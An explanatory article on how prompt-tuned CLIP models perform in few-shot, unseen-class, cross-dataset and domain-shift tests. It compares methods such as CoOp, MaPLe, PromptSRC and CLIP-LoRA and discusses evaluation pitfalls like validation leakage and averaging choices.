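# How prompt-tuned foundation models generalise from few examples to unseen classes and new domains

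## What is prompt tuning, and which shifts is it tested on?

Prompt tuning adapts a large pretrained model to a task by training a small set of extra vectors that the model receives along with its ordinary input. The model's own weights stay fixed. The idea comes from language processing, where people first steered models with written instructions, called prompts, and later replaced the words with trainable vectors. In image recognition, most of the work concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. A few labelled photographs per class are enough to tune a prompt for CLIP. It is much less clear how the tuned model will handle classes, datasets or styles of image not used in tuning, and a large literature since 2022 has tried to measure that.

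### CLIP as a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the version most of these experiments use), so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch, without a fixed list of classes, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs gives N² possible combinations of an image and a text, of which N are the original pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity of those N (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowered it for the other N² − N.

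Suppose now that a task has K classes. Someone writes a sentence for each, say "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns the sentences into K vectors w₁ … w_K. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector x. The probability of class i is a softmax over the similarities:

p(y = i | x) = exp(cos(x, wᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(x, wⱼ) / τ)

The sum runs over all K classes, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If there are only two classes and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the first and 0.25 to the second, the first class gets a probability of about 67% at τ = 0.07, the initial value Radford and colleagues used. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, it gets over 99%. Pretraining sets τ, and prompt tuning does not change it.

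When CLIP is used this way, with a hand-written prompt and no further training, it is called zero-shot CLIP. Mathematically, it is an ordinary linear classifier on image features, except that its weights come from a text encoder. A new set of class names therefore gives a new classifier immediately.

The wording of a prompt can change accuracy by several points. A class name alone can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, "crane" can mean either the machine or the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by putting the name into "A photo of a {label}.", and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points on Caltech101, a smaller collection of everyday objects.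 Finding such wordings takes trial and error, and labelled images to test them on.

### From written to learned prompts

Zhou and colleagues proposed to let training do this work. Their method, Context Optimization or CoOp, keeps the class name and replaces the words around it with M learned vectors, the context vectors. The prompt for class i becomes

tᵢ = (v₁, v₂, …, v_M, cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the word embedding of the class name, that is, the vector or vectors that stand for the name at the input of the text encoder. Each v has 512 numbers, just as a word embedding does, but it need not coincide with any actual word. All classes share the same v₁ … v_M.

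In each training step, the text encoder g turns the K prompts into K class vectors, and the image encoder turns a batch of labelled images into image vectors. The formula above, with g(tᵢ) in place of wᵢ, gives the class probabilities for each image. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(correct class), averaged over the batch. Its gradient is backpropagated through the text encoder to the context vectors. Gradient descent updates only these vectors, so the image vectors stay the same as CLIP's.

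With M = 4, this amounts to 2,048 trainable numbers in a model of roughly 150 million. Training so few helps when labels are scarce. Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet with 16 images per class and an older, weaker image encoder (ResNet-50). Zero-shot CLIP scored 58.18% and CoOp 62.95%, but retraining the image encoder on the same images reduced accuracy to 18.28%. Learning a correction to the text encoder's output gave 60.93%. They took CoOp's lead over this last method as a sign that gradients passed back through the text encoder carry useful information.

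So far, nobody can really read a learned prompt, despite the name. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary items nearest to each learned vector. For a dataset of pet photographs, these included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full strings made little sense. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, since the nearest word may not be what a vector means.

A conventional classifier learns one weight vector per class, so it has none for a class without training images. CoOp avoids this problem because the class name is the only class-specific part of its prompt. To recognise a wind farm with a prompt tuned on scenes such as "cathedral" and "arrival gate", one puts the embedding of "wind farm" after the same context vectors and runs CLIP's unchanged text encoder, which outputs a class vector for wind farms. This depends on all classes sharing the same context vectors. Zhou, Yang and colleagues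 (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, left a version of CoOp with separate context vectors for every class out of their tests on new classes because it does not extend to them in any straightforward way.

The class vector for an unseen class may still be poor, because training adjusted the context to separate the classes it had, and only testing can show how well that context works with other names. "Unseen" here means only that the class was absent from tuning. It may have appeared many times in CLIP's pretraining data, an overlap that *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) tries to remove.

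### Deep prompts

CoOp adds its learned vectors to the input of the text encoder. That encoder is a transformer, a stack of layers that process a sequence of vectors in turn, and so is the image encoder in ViT-B/16, the CLIP version most common in this field. Learned vectors can therefore be added at any layer of either encoder. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two basic options for image models. The shallow version adds learned vectors to the image patches at the first layer, and the later layers process them together. The deep version gives every layer its own learned vectors, which replace the previous layer's outputs for the old ones. For 50 prompts in a model of 86 million parameters, the shallow version adds 0.04% more parameters and the deep version 0.53%. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) still uses this division,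 alongside a category for prompts that a small network generates for each input.

Jia and colleagues trained a classification layer along with the prompts, which ties the model to a fixed list of classes. CLIP does not need that layer because its text encoder supplies the class vectors. *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) puts deep prompts into both of CLIP's encoders, with new vectors in each of the first J layers. At J = 1, the text half of the design is the same as CoOp. A later method, PromptSRC, described in *Self-regulating Prompts* (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023), learns four vectors per layer in the first nine layers of each encoder. Each vector has 512 numbers in the text encoder and 768 in the image encoder, for a total of 9 × 4 × (512 + 768) = 46,080 learned numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's size.

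In principle, generalisation depends on whether the prompts are in the text encoder or the image encoder. Text prompts can change the class vectors, but every image keeps the vector that CLIP gave it. Prompts in the image encoder change the vectors of all images, including those of classes not seen in training. This gives the method more flexibility to fit the task, but it can also disrupt more of CLIP's original behaviour.

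### What each test changes

We can treat a labelled dataset as draws from a distribution with two parts: which labels y occur, p(y), and what the images x of a given label look like, p(x | y).

Having few labelled examples changes neither the set of labels nor p(x | y). The test images come from the same classes and source as the training images, and the only difficulty is that the training sample is very small. With unseen classes, the set of labels is entirely new, but the images still come from the same collection and are framed and photographed in the same way. When only the style or source of the images changes, the labels stay the same but p(x | y) changes, as when familiar classes appear in drawings. Moving to another dataset usually changes both the labels and p(x | y).

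Researchers have a standard test for each case, and Khattak and colleagues ran PromptSRC on all four:

| Test | Images for tuning | Images for testing | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 per class, all classes | Same classes, same dataset | Nothing; the training sample is just small |
| Base to unseen classes | 16 per class, half of the classes | Both halves, same dataset | For the second half, the labels |
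| Cross-dataset transfer | 16 per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes | Ten other datasets | Labels and images |
| Domain generalisation | 16 per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes | Four variants of ImageNet | The look or source of the images |

The shifts in the table overlap. Every row involves few labelled examples, so a poor result on unseen classes combines the effects of the new classes and the small training sample. The overview *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025) notes that nearly all generalisation experiments use 16 shots (labelled images per class) and that few test one, two or four. Cross-dataset tests can also include familiar classes. ImageNet consists mostly of objects and includes many dog breeds, and Zhou and colleagues point to this to explain why prompts learned on ImageNet do well on Caltech101 and on a dataset of cats and dogs.

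The four ImageNet variants test different kinds of shift. ImageNetV2 (10,000 images) repeats the original collection process with new sources, so it is the mildest shift. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 sketches of the same 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R covers 200 of the classes with 30,000 images such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-A, also with 200 classes, has 7,500 real photographs chosen because existing classifiers got them wrong, so it tests difficulty at least as much as style.

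### The eleven datasets and the protocol

The datasets have hardly changed since the CoOp paper, where Zhou and colleagues took eleven from the larger set in the CLIP paper and listed them with these figures and hand-written prompts:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test images | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | General objects | 1,000 | 50,000 | a photo of a {class}. |
| Caltech101 | General objects | 100 | 2,465 | a photo of a {class}. |
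| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,669 | a photo of a {class}, a type of pet. |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 196 | 8,041 | a photo of a {class}. |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 102 | 2,463 | a photo of a {class}, a type of flower. |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | 30,300 | a photo of {class}, a type of food. |
| FGVCAircraft | Aircraft models | 100 | 3,333 | a photo of a {class}, a type of aircraft. |
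| SUN397 | Scenes | 397 | 19,850 | a photo of a {class}. |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | 1,692 | {class} texture. |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 10 | 8,100 | a centered satellite photo of {class}. |
| UCF101 | Human actions, one frame per video | 101 | 3,783 | a photo of a person doing {class}. |

The test on unseen classes came a year later with CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp that makes the prompt depend on the image. Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each dataset into two equal groups, base and new. They tuned the prompt on 16 random training images per base class, then tested it on the original test images of both groups. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. They scored the two groups separately, so for an image of a new class, the model chooses only among the names of the new classes, which is easier than choosing among all the names.

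Later papers use this protocol almost unchanged. Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, use the same eleven datasets, the same halves and 16 shots. Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar (2026), in *ProCAP*, run the same three generalisation tests, and *PPOM* (2026) describes the even split as standard. Results from five years are therefore roughly comparable, but the protocol's several quirks affect the whole literature.

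The base and unseen classes are not equally hard. Zero-shot CLIP, which is trained on neither, averages 69.34% on the base classes and 74.22% on the unseen ones. The gap is more than 11 points on StanfordCars and goes the other way on ImageNet. A tuned prompt's accuracy on unseen classes should therefore be compared with zero-shot CLIP's on the same classes, since the difference between a method's own two scores is not very informative. Even this comparison is slightly flawed because, as Zhou and colleagues note, CLIP's developers tuned the hand-written prompts with all the test classes in view, which gives the baseline an advantage over prompts tuned only on base classes.

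The average also gives every dataset the same weight, although EuroSAT's base half has five classes and 80 training images and ImageNet's has 500 classes and 8,000 images. Random guessing scores 20% on the first and 0.2% on the second. EuroSAT scores are also noisy. For CoOp, Marouf and colleagues report a spread between runs of 5.75 points on EuroSAT, compared with 0.60 on Caltech101 (in the combined score explained under the next heading). If that spread is a standard deviation, the mean of three EuroSAT runs is uncertain by about 3.3 points, which alone makes the eleven-dataset average uncertain by 0.3 points. That is close to one of the two main improvements their paper reports, 0.33 points.

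Settings such as learning rates also have to be chosen using some data. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) criticises the few-shot protocol inherited from CoOp for implicitly requiring labelled images beyond the stated shots. As *LE-GDA* (2026) points out, the protocol also has no separate test set for ImageNet, so people test on the official validation images, and anyone who also uses validation images to choose settings is tuning on the test data. *LE-GDA* divides the 50 validation images of each class into 10 for selection and 40 for testing, which is an easy fix but not yet standard practice.

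### The harmonic mean

Papers usually sum up the two accuracies in one number, the harmonic mean:

H = 2 × base × unseen / (base + unseen)

Zhou and colleagues report that CoOp averages 82.69% on base classes and 63.22% on unseen ones. The harmonic mean of the two is H = 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66%. This is 1.30 points below their ordinary average of 72.96%. The gap always equals (base − unseen)² / (2 × (base + unseen)), so it is very small when the two accuracies are close and grows quickly as they move apart.

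The ordinary average and H rank the methods differently. Zero-shot CLIP scores 69.34 on seen classes and 74.22 on unseen ones, which gives an ordinary average of 71.78 and an H of 71.70. CoOp is 1.2 points better than zero-shot CLIP by the ordinary average, but slightly worse by H. Both rankings are valid because the two averages give different weight to unseen-class accuracy. Someone who knows which classes an application will encounter would do better to look at the two accuracies separately.

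The usual "average H" over eleven datasets is the harmonic mean of the average base accuracy and the average unseen accuracy, as in the calculation above. Computing H for each dataset first and then averaging gives 70.83 for CoOp and 71.59 for zero-shot CLIP, which widens CoOp's deficit from 0.04 to 0.76 points. Copied baselines can differ by even more. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* lists CoOp with 67.99% accuracy on unseen classes and an H of 74.60, almost three points above the H in the CoCoOp paper.

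Some tables mix the two ways of averaging. Marouf and colleagues average per-dataset values for their own runs but print the conventional figure for published methods, as their caption explains. One of the published methods is KgCoOp, a variant of CoOp that keeps the text vectors near those of the hand-written prompt. The table lists KgCoOp at 77.01 and their own method, which builds on it, at 76.76, so their method appears to be a quarter of a point worse. With the same averaging for both, it is 0.05 points better.

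## How well does a tuned prompt learn from one to sixteen images per class?

In the few-shot test, only the number of labelled images per class varies. Khattak and colleagues ran it for PromptSRC and four other methods with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Their average accuracies over the eleven datasets, in per cent, were:

| Method | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
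| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 45.8 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| CoOp | 67.6 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| CoCoOp | 66.8 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| MaPLe | 69.3 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| PromptSRC | 72.3 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 80.7 | 82.9 |

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) report in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that zero-shot CLIP averages 65.1% on the same datasets. The linear classifier learns one weight vector per class from the image vectors and ignores the class names. With one image per class, it scores almost 20 points below zero-shot CLIP. It overtakes zero-shot CLIP between two and four images per class, and at 16 it is only a point behind CoOp. CoOp and MaPLe gain about three points each time the number of images doubles. CoCoOp learns more slowly and ends five points below CoOp.

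The gain from tuning varies a lot between datasets. With 16 shots, PromptSRC is about 18 points better than zero-shot CLIP on average, and two thirds of that gain comes from four datasets: EuroSAT, DTD, Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft. On EuroSAT, accuracy rises from 48% to 92%. On Food101, where zero-shot CLIP already gets 86% right, 16 images per class add 1.4 points. CoOp stays below zero-shot CLIP on this dataset at every number of shots.

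Khattak and colleagues report that PromptSRC beats MaPLe by an average of 3.05, 2.72, 2.59, 1.80 and 1.07 points at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. (The averages in their table imply a four-shot lead of 3.0, but 2.59 is probably closer, because MaPLe's eleven separate results average about 75.7, not the printed 75.4.) The one-shot lead is largest on ImageNet (5.5 points), SUN397 (4.9) and Food101 (4.4), and only 1.3 points on EuroSAT. On ImageNet and Food101, one-shot MaPLe is four to six points worse than zero-shot CLIP, so much of PromptSRC's advantage there comes from preserving what CLIP could already do.

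### When one image does harm

Like MaPLe, CoOp can make CLIP worse. In the same experiments, one-shot CoOp scores below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, Caltech101, Food101 and FGVCAircraft. The losses can be severe with the weaker ResNet-50 image encoder. For FGVCAircraft, *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) lists 17.16% for zero-shot CLIP and 8.59% for one-shot CoOp.

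Newer methods can also be less accurate than zero-shot CLIP when they have only one image per class. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports a one-shot average of 63.70% for TCP, which builds part of its prompt from each class's text vector, against 65.31% for zero-shot CLIP. TCP is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on eight of the eleven datasets. With 16 shots it reaches 81.29%, ahead of CoOp and MaPLe.

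A single photograph has many features unrelated to its class, such as the background or the lighting. With one image per class, a prompt can lower the training loss by using these features to tell the classes apart, without learning anything useful. Zero-shot CLIP's class vectors, in contrast, draw on 400 million image-text pairs. Training on one image per class is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy where CLIP is already good and to help where the class names alone work badly, as on EuroSAT.

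*The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* gives an idea of how little weight a few images may deserve. It studies classifiers that mix the text vector t of a class with the mean m of its training images' vectors:

p(λ) = λm + (1 − λ)t

On Food101 with four shots, accuracy is highest at λ ≈ 0.09, which puts 91% of the weight on the text vector. A standard statistical approach treats the image mean as a noisy estimate of the true class mean and the text vector as a biased one, then chooses the λ that minimises the expected squared error. This gives λ ≈ 0.96 and lowers accuracy by 14.2 points, because most of the squared distance between text and image vectors (78% on average) comes from an offset that all classes share. The calculation counts this offset as error, but it hardly affects which class gets the highest score.

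Constraints that keep a classifier close to zero-shot CLIP help most when labels are fewest, because smaller samples are more misleading. PromptSRC's shrinking lead over MaPLe fits this, although the two methods differ in more than their constraints. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a linear classifier that starts from CLIP's text vectors, with and without a penalty for moving away from them. The penalty for each class c is proportional to λ_c‖t_c − w_c‖², where t_c is the text vector and w_c the learned one. They set λ_c to the average probability that zero-shot CLIP assigns to class c on that class's training images, so the penalty is stronger for classes that CLIP already classifies well. The version with the penalty, CLAP, outperformed the one without it by 1.51, 1.19, 1.15, 0.65 and 0.20 points at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots.

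Constraining a tuned prompt can make it perform worse when more images are available. Zanella and Ben Ayed compared CoOp with its constrained variant, KgCoOp. KgCoOp was two points better at one image per class, equal at four, and 2.7 points worse at 16.

### Adapters, low-rank updates and linear classifiers

Prompt tuning is one of several ways to adapt CLIP with little computation. CLIP-Adapter puts a small trainable network after the image encoder and adds its output to the image vector. TIP-Adapter stores the vectors of the training images and raises a class's score when a test image resembles that class's stored examples. Its variant TIP-Adapter-F also trains the stored vectors. TaskRes adds a learned offset to each class's text vector.

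Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the encoders themselves. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices. Zanella and Ben Ayed use rank 2, so for a 512 × 512 matrix they train 2,048 numbers instead of 262,144. B starts at zero, which means that training begins with the original CLIP. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs as fast as before. Their method, CLIP-LoRA, does this for the query, key and value matrices in every layer of both encoders. They compared it with prompts and adapters on the usual eleven datasets, again with ViT-B/16:

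| Method | What it trains | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 16 context vectors | Text prompt | 67.6 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| MaPLe | Deep prompts in both encoders | 66.4 | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| PLOT++ | Prompts matched to local image features | 70.7 | 76.9 | 82.1 |
| CLIP-Adapter | Network after the image encoder | 65.7 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| TIP-Adapter-F | Stored image vectors | 70.9 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
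| TaskRes | Offsets to the text vectors | 70.8 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| CLIP-LoRA | Low-rank changes to both encoders | 72.5 | 77.4 | 83.0 |

CLIP-LoRA has the best average at each of these shot counts and trains faster than the prompt methods it was timed against. On ImageNet with 16 shots, it took 50 minutes on one A100 graphics card, compared with two hours for CoOp and 15.5 hours for PLOT++. However, CLIP-LoRA has no constraint, and on Food101 it stays about two points below zero-shot CLIP even with 16 shots.

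PromptSRC is missing from this comparison. Its published averages (72.3, 78.4 and 82.9) are within a point of CLIP-LoRA's, so the two seem roughly level, though the results come from separate papers.

Such comparisons need some caution. MaPLe's one-shot average is 66.4% in Zanella and Ben Ayed's runs and 69.3% in Khattak and colleagues' PromptSRC paper, a gap almost as large as PromptSRC's lead over MaPLe. The gap comes entirely from EuroSAT, where MaPLe scores 29.1% in Zanella and Ben Ayed's runs and 71.8% in the PromptSRC paper. Without EuroSAT, MaPLe's average is about a point higher in Zanella and Ben Ayed's runs. They trained MaPLe with the procedure designed for the test on unseen classes, whereas Khattak and colleagues say they used each method's best settings.

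The 2025 paper that tested TCP also introduced CAPEL, which starts from 50 descriptions of each class written by a language model and trains their text vectors directly. CAPEL beats every other method in that paper at every number of shots, with 72.97% at one shot and 82.45% at 16. But the paper does not include PromptSRC, whose averages, published two years earlier, are slightly higher at two or more shots.

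Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger posed a larger challenge to prompt tuning in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (November 2026). They retrained all of CLIP's weights on the few images, an approach most researchers had dismissed as hopeless. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had seen accuracy collapse when they retrained the image encoder. Mrabah and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for every dataset. Across eleven datasets, their method was more accurate on average than CoOp, LoRA, LP++ (another well-initialised linear classifier) and two methods that train a sparse subset of the weights, at every number of shots and with three versions of CLIP.

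They blame earlier failures on Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its usual size. With only a few images, this estimate is too small, so the steps are too large. At the same learning rate, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's on the three datasets they examined. When they shrank Adam's first step to match, its average accuracy on six datasets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. Lowering the learning rate also worked, so step size seems to matter more than the choice of optimiser.

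This weakens the usual argument that few labels require few trainable parameters. It does not fully settle the ranking, because Mrabah and colleagues do not name MaPLe or PromptSRC among the competitors. Prompts also keep a practical advantage, since a new task requires storing only the newly trained parameters, not another copy of CLIP. Khattak and colleagues count about 46,000 of these parameters for PromptSRC and 3.55 million for MaPLe.

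### Settings chosen with uncounted labels

Many few-shot methods have a setting that controls how far the classifier may move from zero-shot CLIP. In CLIP-Adapter, for example, the new image vector is v + αf(v), where f is the trained network and a larger α gives the training images more influence. The best value depends on the dataset. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that a linear classifier does best on OxfordPets if training stops well short of fitting the training images, whereas a close fit does no harm on Flowers102. A user with only a few labelled images per class cannot easily tell which case applies.

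Researchers often solved this problem with additional labels. *CLIP-Adapter* reports the best result from a search over α on each dataset. TIP-Adapter's code searches for its corresponding setting between 1.17 and 7 on ImageNet and between 10 and 50 on Flowers102, so the range itself reflects prior knowledge of the dataset. For ImageNet, the code runs this search on the test images. *LE-GDA* points out the same flaw in the reference code of GDA-CLIP, a method that fits a Gaussian to each class's image vectors.

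To measure how much this matters, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found the best settings for CLIP-Adapter, TIP-Adapter and TaskRes on each dataset, using its entire test set. They used those settings to adapt CLIP to each of the other datasets, and compared the results with their linear classifier, which used the same settings on every dataset. With transferred settings, the methods usually did worse than the linear classifier, by 21% in the worst case.

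The linear classifier in this experiment is much better than the one in the PromptSRC paper. Linear classifiers had a bad reputation in this field mainly because people had set them up badly. This one starts from CLIP's text vectors, keeps every class vector at length 1, uses CLIP's temperature and trains on randomly cropped, zoomed and flipped copies of the images. With ResNet-50 and one image per class, its average accuracy is 61.28%. Starting from random vectors instead lowers this to 30.42%, and dropping the fixed length lowers it to 48.67%.

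Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also ran all the adapters with one fixed configuration and no validation labels. With one shot, CLIP-Adapter averaged 58.43%, TIP-Adapter-F 60.29%, an enhanced version of TaskRes 61.44% and CLAP 62.79%. With 16 shots, CLIP-Adapter averaged 73.35%, TIP-Adapter-F 71.40%, the enhanced TaskRes 74.42% and CLAP 74.57%, compared with 74.37% for the plain linear classifier. TaskRes therefore performed well under these conditions. The researchers show that its basic version is mathematically the same as a linear classifier with a different learning rate.

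The transfer experiment did not include prompt methods, so it does not show that prompts are as sensitive to their settings as adapters. The prompt scores in the comparison came from earlier papers, and CLAP's advantage over the prompt method ProGrad was only 0.2 points with one shot and 0.3 with 16. But prompt methods can also depend on validation data. PromptSRC averages the prompts from different stages of training, and Khattak and colleagues chose the weights on validation images. They centred the average on epoch 45 of 50 for StanfordCars, Flowers102, FGVCAircraft, DTD and EuroSAT, and on epoch 30 for the other six datasets. CLIP gains a lot from training on the first five, so this choice also uses knowledge that a few labelled images might not provide.

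A few extra labels can be used either for validation or for training. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two options with equal numbers of labels. With one training image and one validation image per class, the best competing method, which fine-tunes part of CLIP, reached 64.7%, while CLAP, trained on both images, reached 66.1%. The two methods were about equal with eight training images and four validation images per class. With 16 and four, the method that used validation reached 77.1% and CLAP reached 75.1%.

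*The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, a later paper from a different group, also supports simple classifiers. The separate group matters because Ismail Ben Ayed is an author of the CLAP, CLIP-LoRA and full fine-tuning papers. The new paper reran CLAP and LP++ on ten datasets with five pretrained models. Both beat the mixture of text and image vectors, CLAP by 1.9 points and LP++ by 1.5, even when the mixture used the best possible λ for the test set. It also shows how to choose λ without extra labels, by leaving out each training image in turn and finding which value classifies the left-out images best. This came within 0.9 points of the accuracy with the best possible λ, but it needs at least two images per class.

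Another option is to choose the settings once on ImageNet and use them for every dataset. *Project and Mix* (2026) did this for several training-free methods and found that the methods' results were uneven across 14 datasets. Using validation labels is still common. The main results in *LE-GDA* (October 2026), for example, rely on them.

### Variation with the images drawn

Few-shot results also depend on which images are in the training set. For one-shot CoOp on EuroSAT, *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 54.3% over three random seeds, with a spread of 6.9 points. The spread falls to 2.0 points with four shots and 0.5 with 16. One-shot EuroSAT is an extreme case because the training set has only ten images. A one-shot training set for ImageNet has 1,000, so unlucky choices tend to average out.

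Constraints and good starting points also reduce this variation. In the ResNet-50 results that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues list, one-shot CoOp varies by 5.5 points on EuroSAT and CLAP by 0.8. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the spread is 2.1 points for CoOp and 0.6 for CLAP. CAPEL's reported one-shot spread is 2.7 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on EuroSAT, which is hard to reconcile with the sizes of the training sets.

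Three runs are too few to separate methods with similar accuracy. If the 6.9 points for CoOp are a standard deviation, the mean of three runs is uncertain by about four points. Giving every method the same training images helps, since an unlucky draw then affects all of them. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* does this with five draws per setting, and its 95% interval for CLAP's 1.9-point advantage still runs from 0.9 to 3.0 points.

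A result can be unreliable even when repeated runs agree closely, because the runs all share the same settings. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* reports 43.1% for TIP-Adapter-F on one-shot EuroSAT, with a spread of only 0.1 points between runs, but Zanella and Ben Ayed report 67.8% for the same method and dataset.

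## Why does a tuned prompt lose accuracy on classes it was not trained on?

The gains from few-shot tuning largely disappear on classes without training images. In the CoCoOp paper, Zhou and colleagues found that CoOp raised average accuracy on the base classes from 69.34% to 82.69% but lowered it on the unseen classes from 74.22% to 63.22%. Five of the datasets show how much the damage varies:

| Dataset | Base, zero-shot CLIP | Base, CoOp | Unseen, zero-shot CLIP | Unseen, CoOp | Change on unseen |
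|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 70.53 | 84.69 | 77.50 | 56.05 | −21.45 |
| DTD | 53.24 | 79.44 | 59.90 | 41.18 | −18.72 |
| Flowers102 | 72.08 | 97.60 | 77.80 | 59.67 | −18.13 |
| EuroSAT | 56.48 | 92.19 | 64.05 | 54.74 | −9.31 |
| ImageNet | 72.43 | 76.47 | 68.14 | 67.88 | −0.26 |

CoOp is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the unseen classes of all eleven datasets. The last column shows how much accuracy is lost through tuning. The gap between CoOp's scores on seen and unseen classes is not a reliable measure of this loss, because the two sets of classes are not equally hard.

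Researchers usually call this overfitting, but it differs from the ordinary kind, in which a model fits its training images and then does badly on new images of the same classes. CoOp improves accuracy on new images of the base classes on ten of the eleven datasets, so what it learns about those classes applies beyond the training images, but it does not carry over to other classes. The exception is Food101, where accuracy on the base classes drops from 90.10% to 88.33%, so some ordinary overfitting probably occurs there.

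Training on more images per class does not raise accuracy on unseen classes either. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023), which introduced KgCoOp, reports results for CoOp with 4, 8 and 16 images per class (shots). CoOp's accuracy on the classes it was trained on rose from 78.43% to 80.73% and then 82.63%, while its accuracy on unseen classes stayed at about 68%. With the ResNet-50 image encoder, accuracy on unseen classes fell from 59.69% at 4 shots to 57.40% at 16.

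### What the loss leaves out

CoOp's loss compares an image only with the base classes. If B is the set of base classes and w_j = g(v, c_j) is the class vector that the text encoder produces from the context v and the class name c_j, the gradient for one image x is

∂L/∂v = (1/τ) Σ_{j∈B} (p_j − y_j) · ∂cos(x, w_j)/∂v

Here p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sum includes only base classes. An update Δv lowers the loss if it raises the score of the correct class relative to the other base classes.

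The same update also changes the class vector of every unseen class u, by roughly (∂w_u/∂v)Δv, because all names share one context. The loss does not depend on those vectors, so it does not measure whether the change that is best for the base classes helps the unseen ones, harms them or has no effect.

Zhou and colleagues blame CoOp's static context, which stays the same for every image once training ends. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a hand-written prompt is just as static and does much better on unseen classes. Having too few trainable parameters doesn't explain the loss either, because on ImageNet, CoOp did worse on unseen classes with 60 context vectors than with four.

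### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that all vectors lie in a plane and that the model picks the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image vector. The context is a single number s, which multiplies the first coordinate of every class vector, and s = 1 is the hand-written prompt. The base classes A and B have the vectors (s, 1) and (−s, 1). The unseen classes C and D have the vectors (s, 2) and (2s, 1). Each class has one image, whose vector points in the same direction as the class vector at s = 1. The image vectors stay fixed because CoOp does not train the image encoder.

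| Class | In training? | Image | Class vector at s = 1 | Class vector at s = 3 | Prediction at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 45° | 45° | 18° | A |
| B | Yes | 135° | 135° | 162° | B |
| C | No | 63° | 63° | 34° | C |
| D | No | 27° | 27° | 9° | C (wrong) |

Raising s from 1 to 3 turns the vectors of A and B away from each other. For an image of A, the cosine with its own class falls from 1 to 0.89, but the cosine with B falls further, from 0 to −0.45. The lead of the correct class therefore grows from 1 to 1.34, and with τ = 1 its probability rises from 73% to 79%. The same happens for B, so the loss goes down and gradient descent keeps increasing s.

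The vectors of C and D turn too, both towards the horizontal axis. The image of D is now 7° from C's vector and 17° from D's, so the model labels it C. As in the standard test, the model chooses only between C and D. Its accuracy on them falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing. This error appears only once s passes about 2.3.

The same change in s would have helped other unseen classes. If their vectors were (s, 2) and (−s, 2), for example, the correct class's lead would increase from 0.40 to 0.74. The effect depends on whether the unseen classes differ from each other in the same ways as the base classes do. This may be why CoOp loses so little on ImageNet, where a context has to separate 500 varied base classes and is therefore more likely to suit the other 500. But the number of classes is not the only factor, since CoOp loses just two points on OxfordPets, which has fewer than 20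 base classes.

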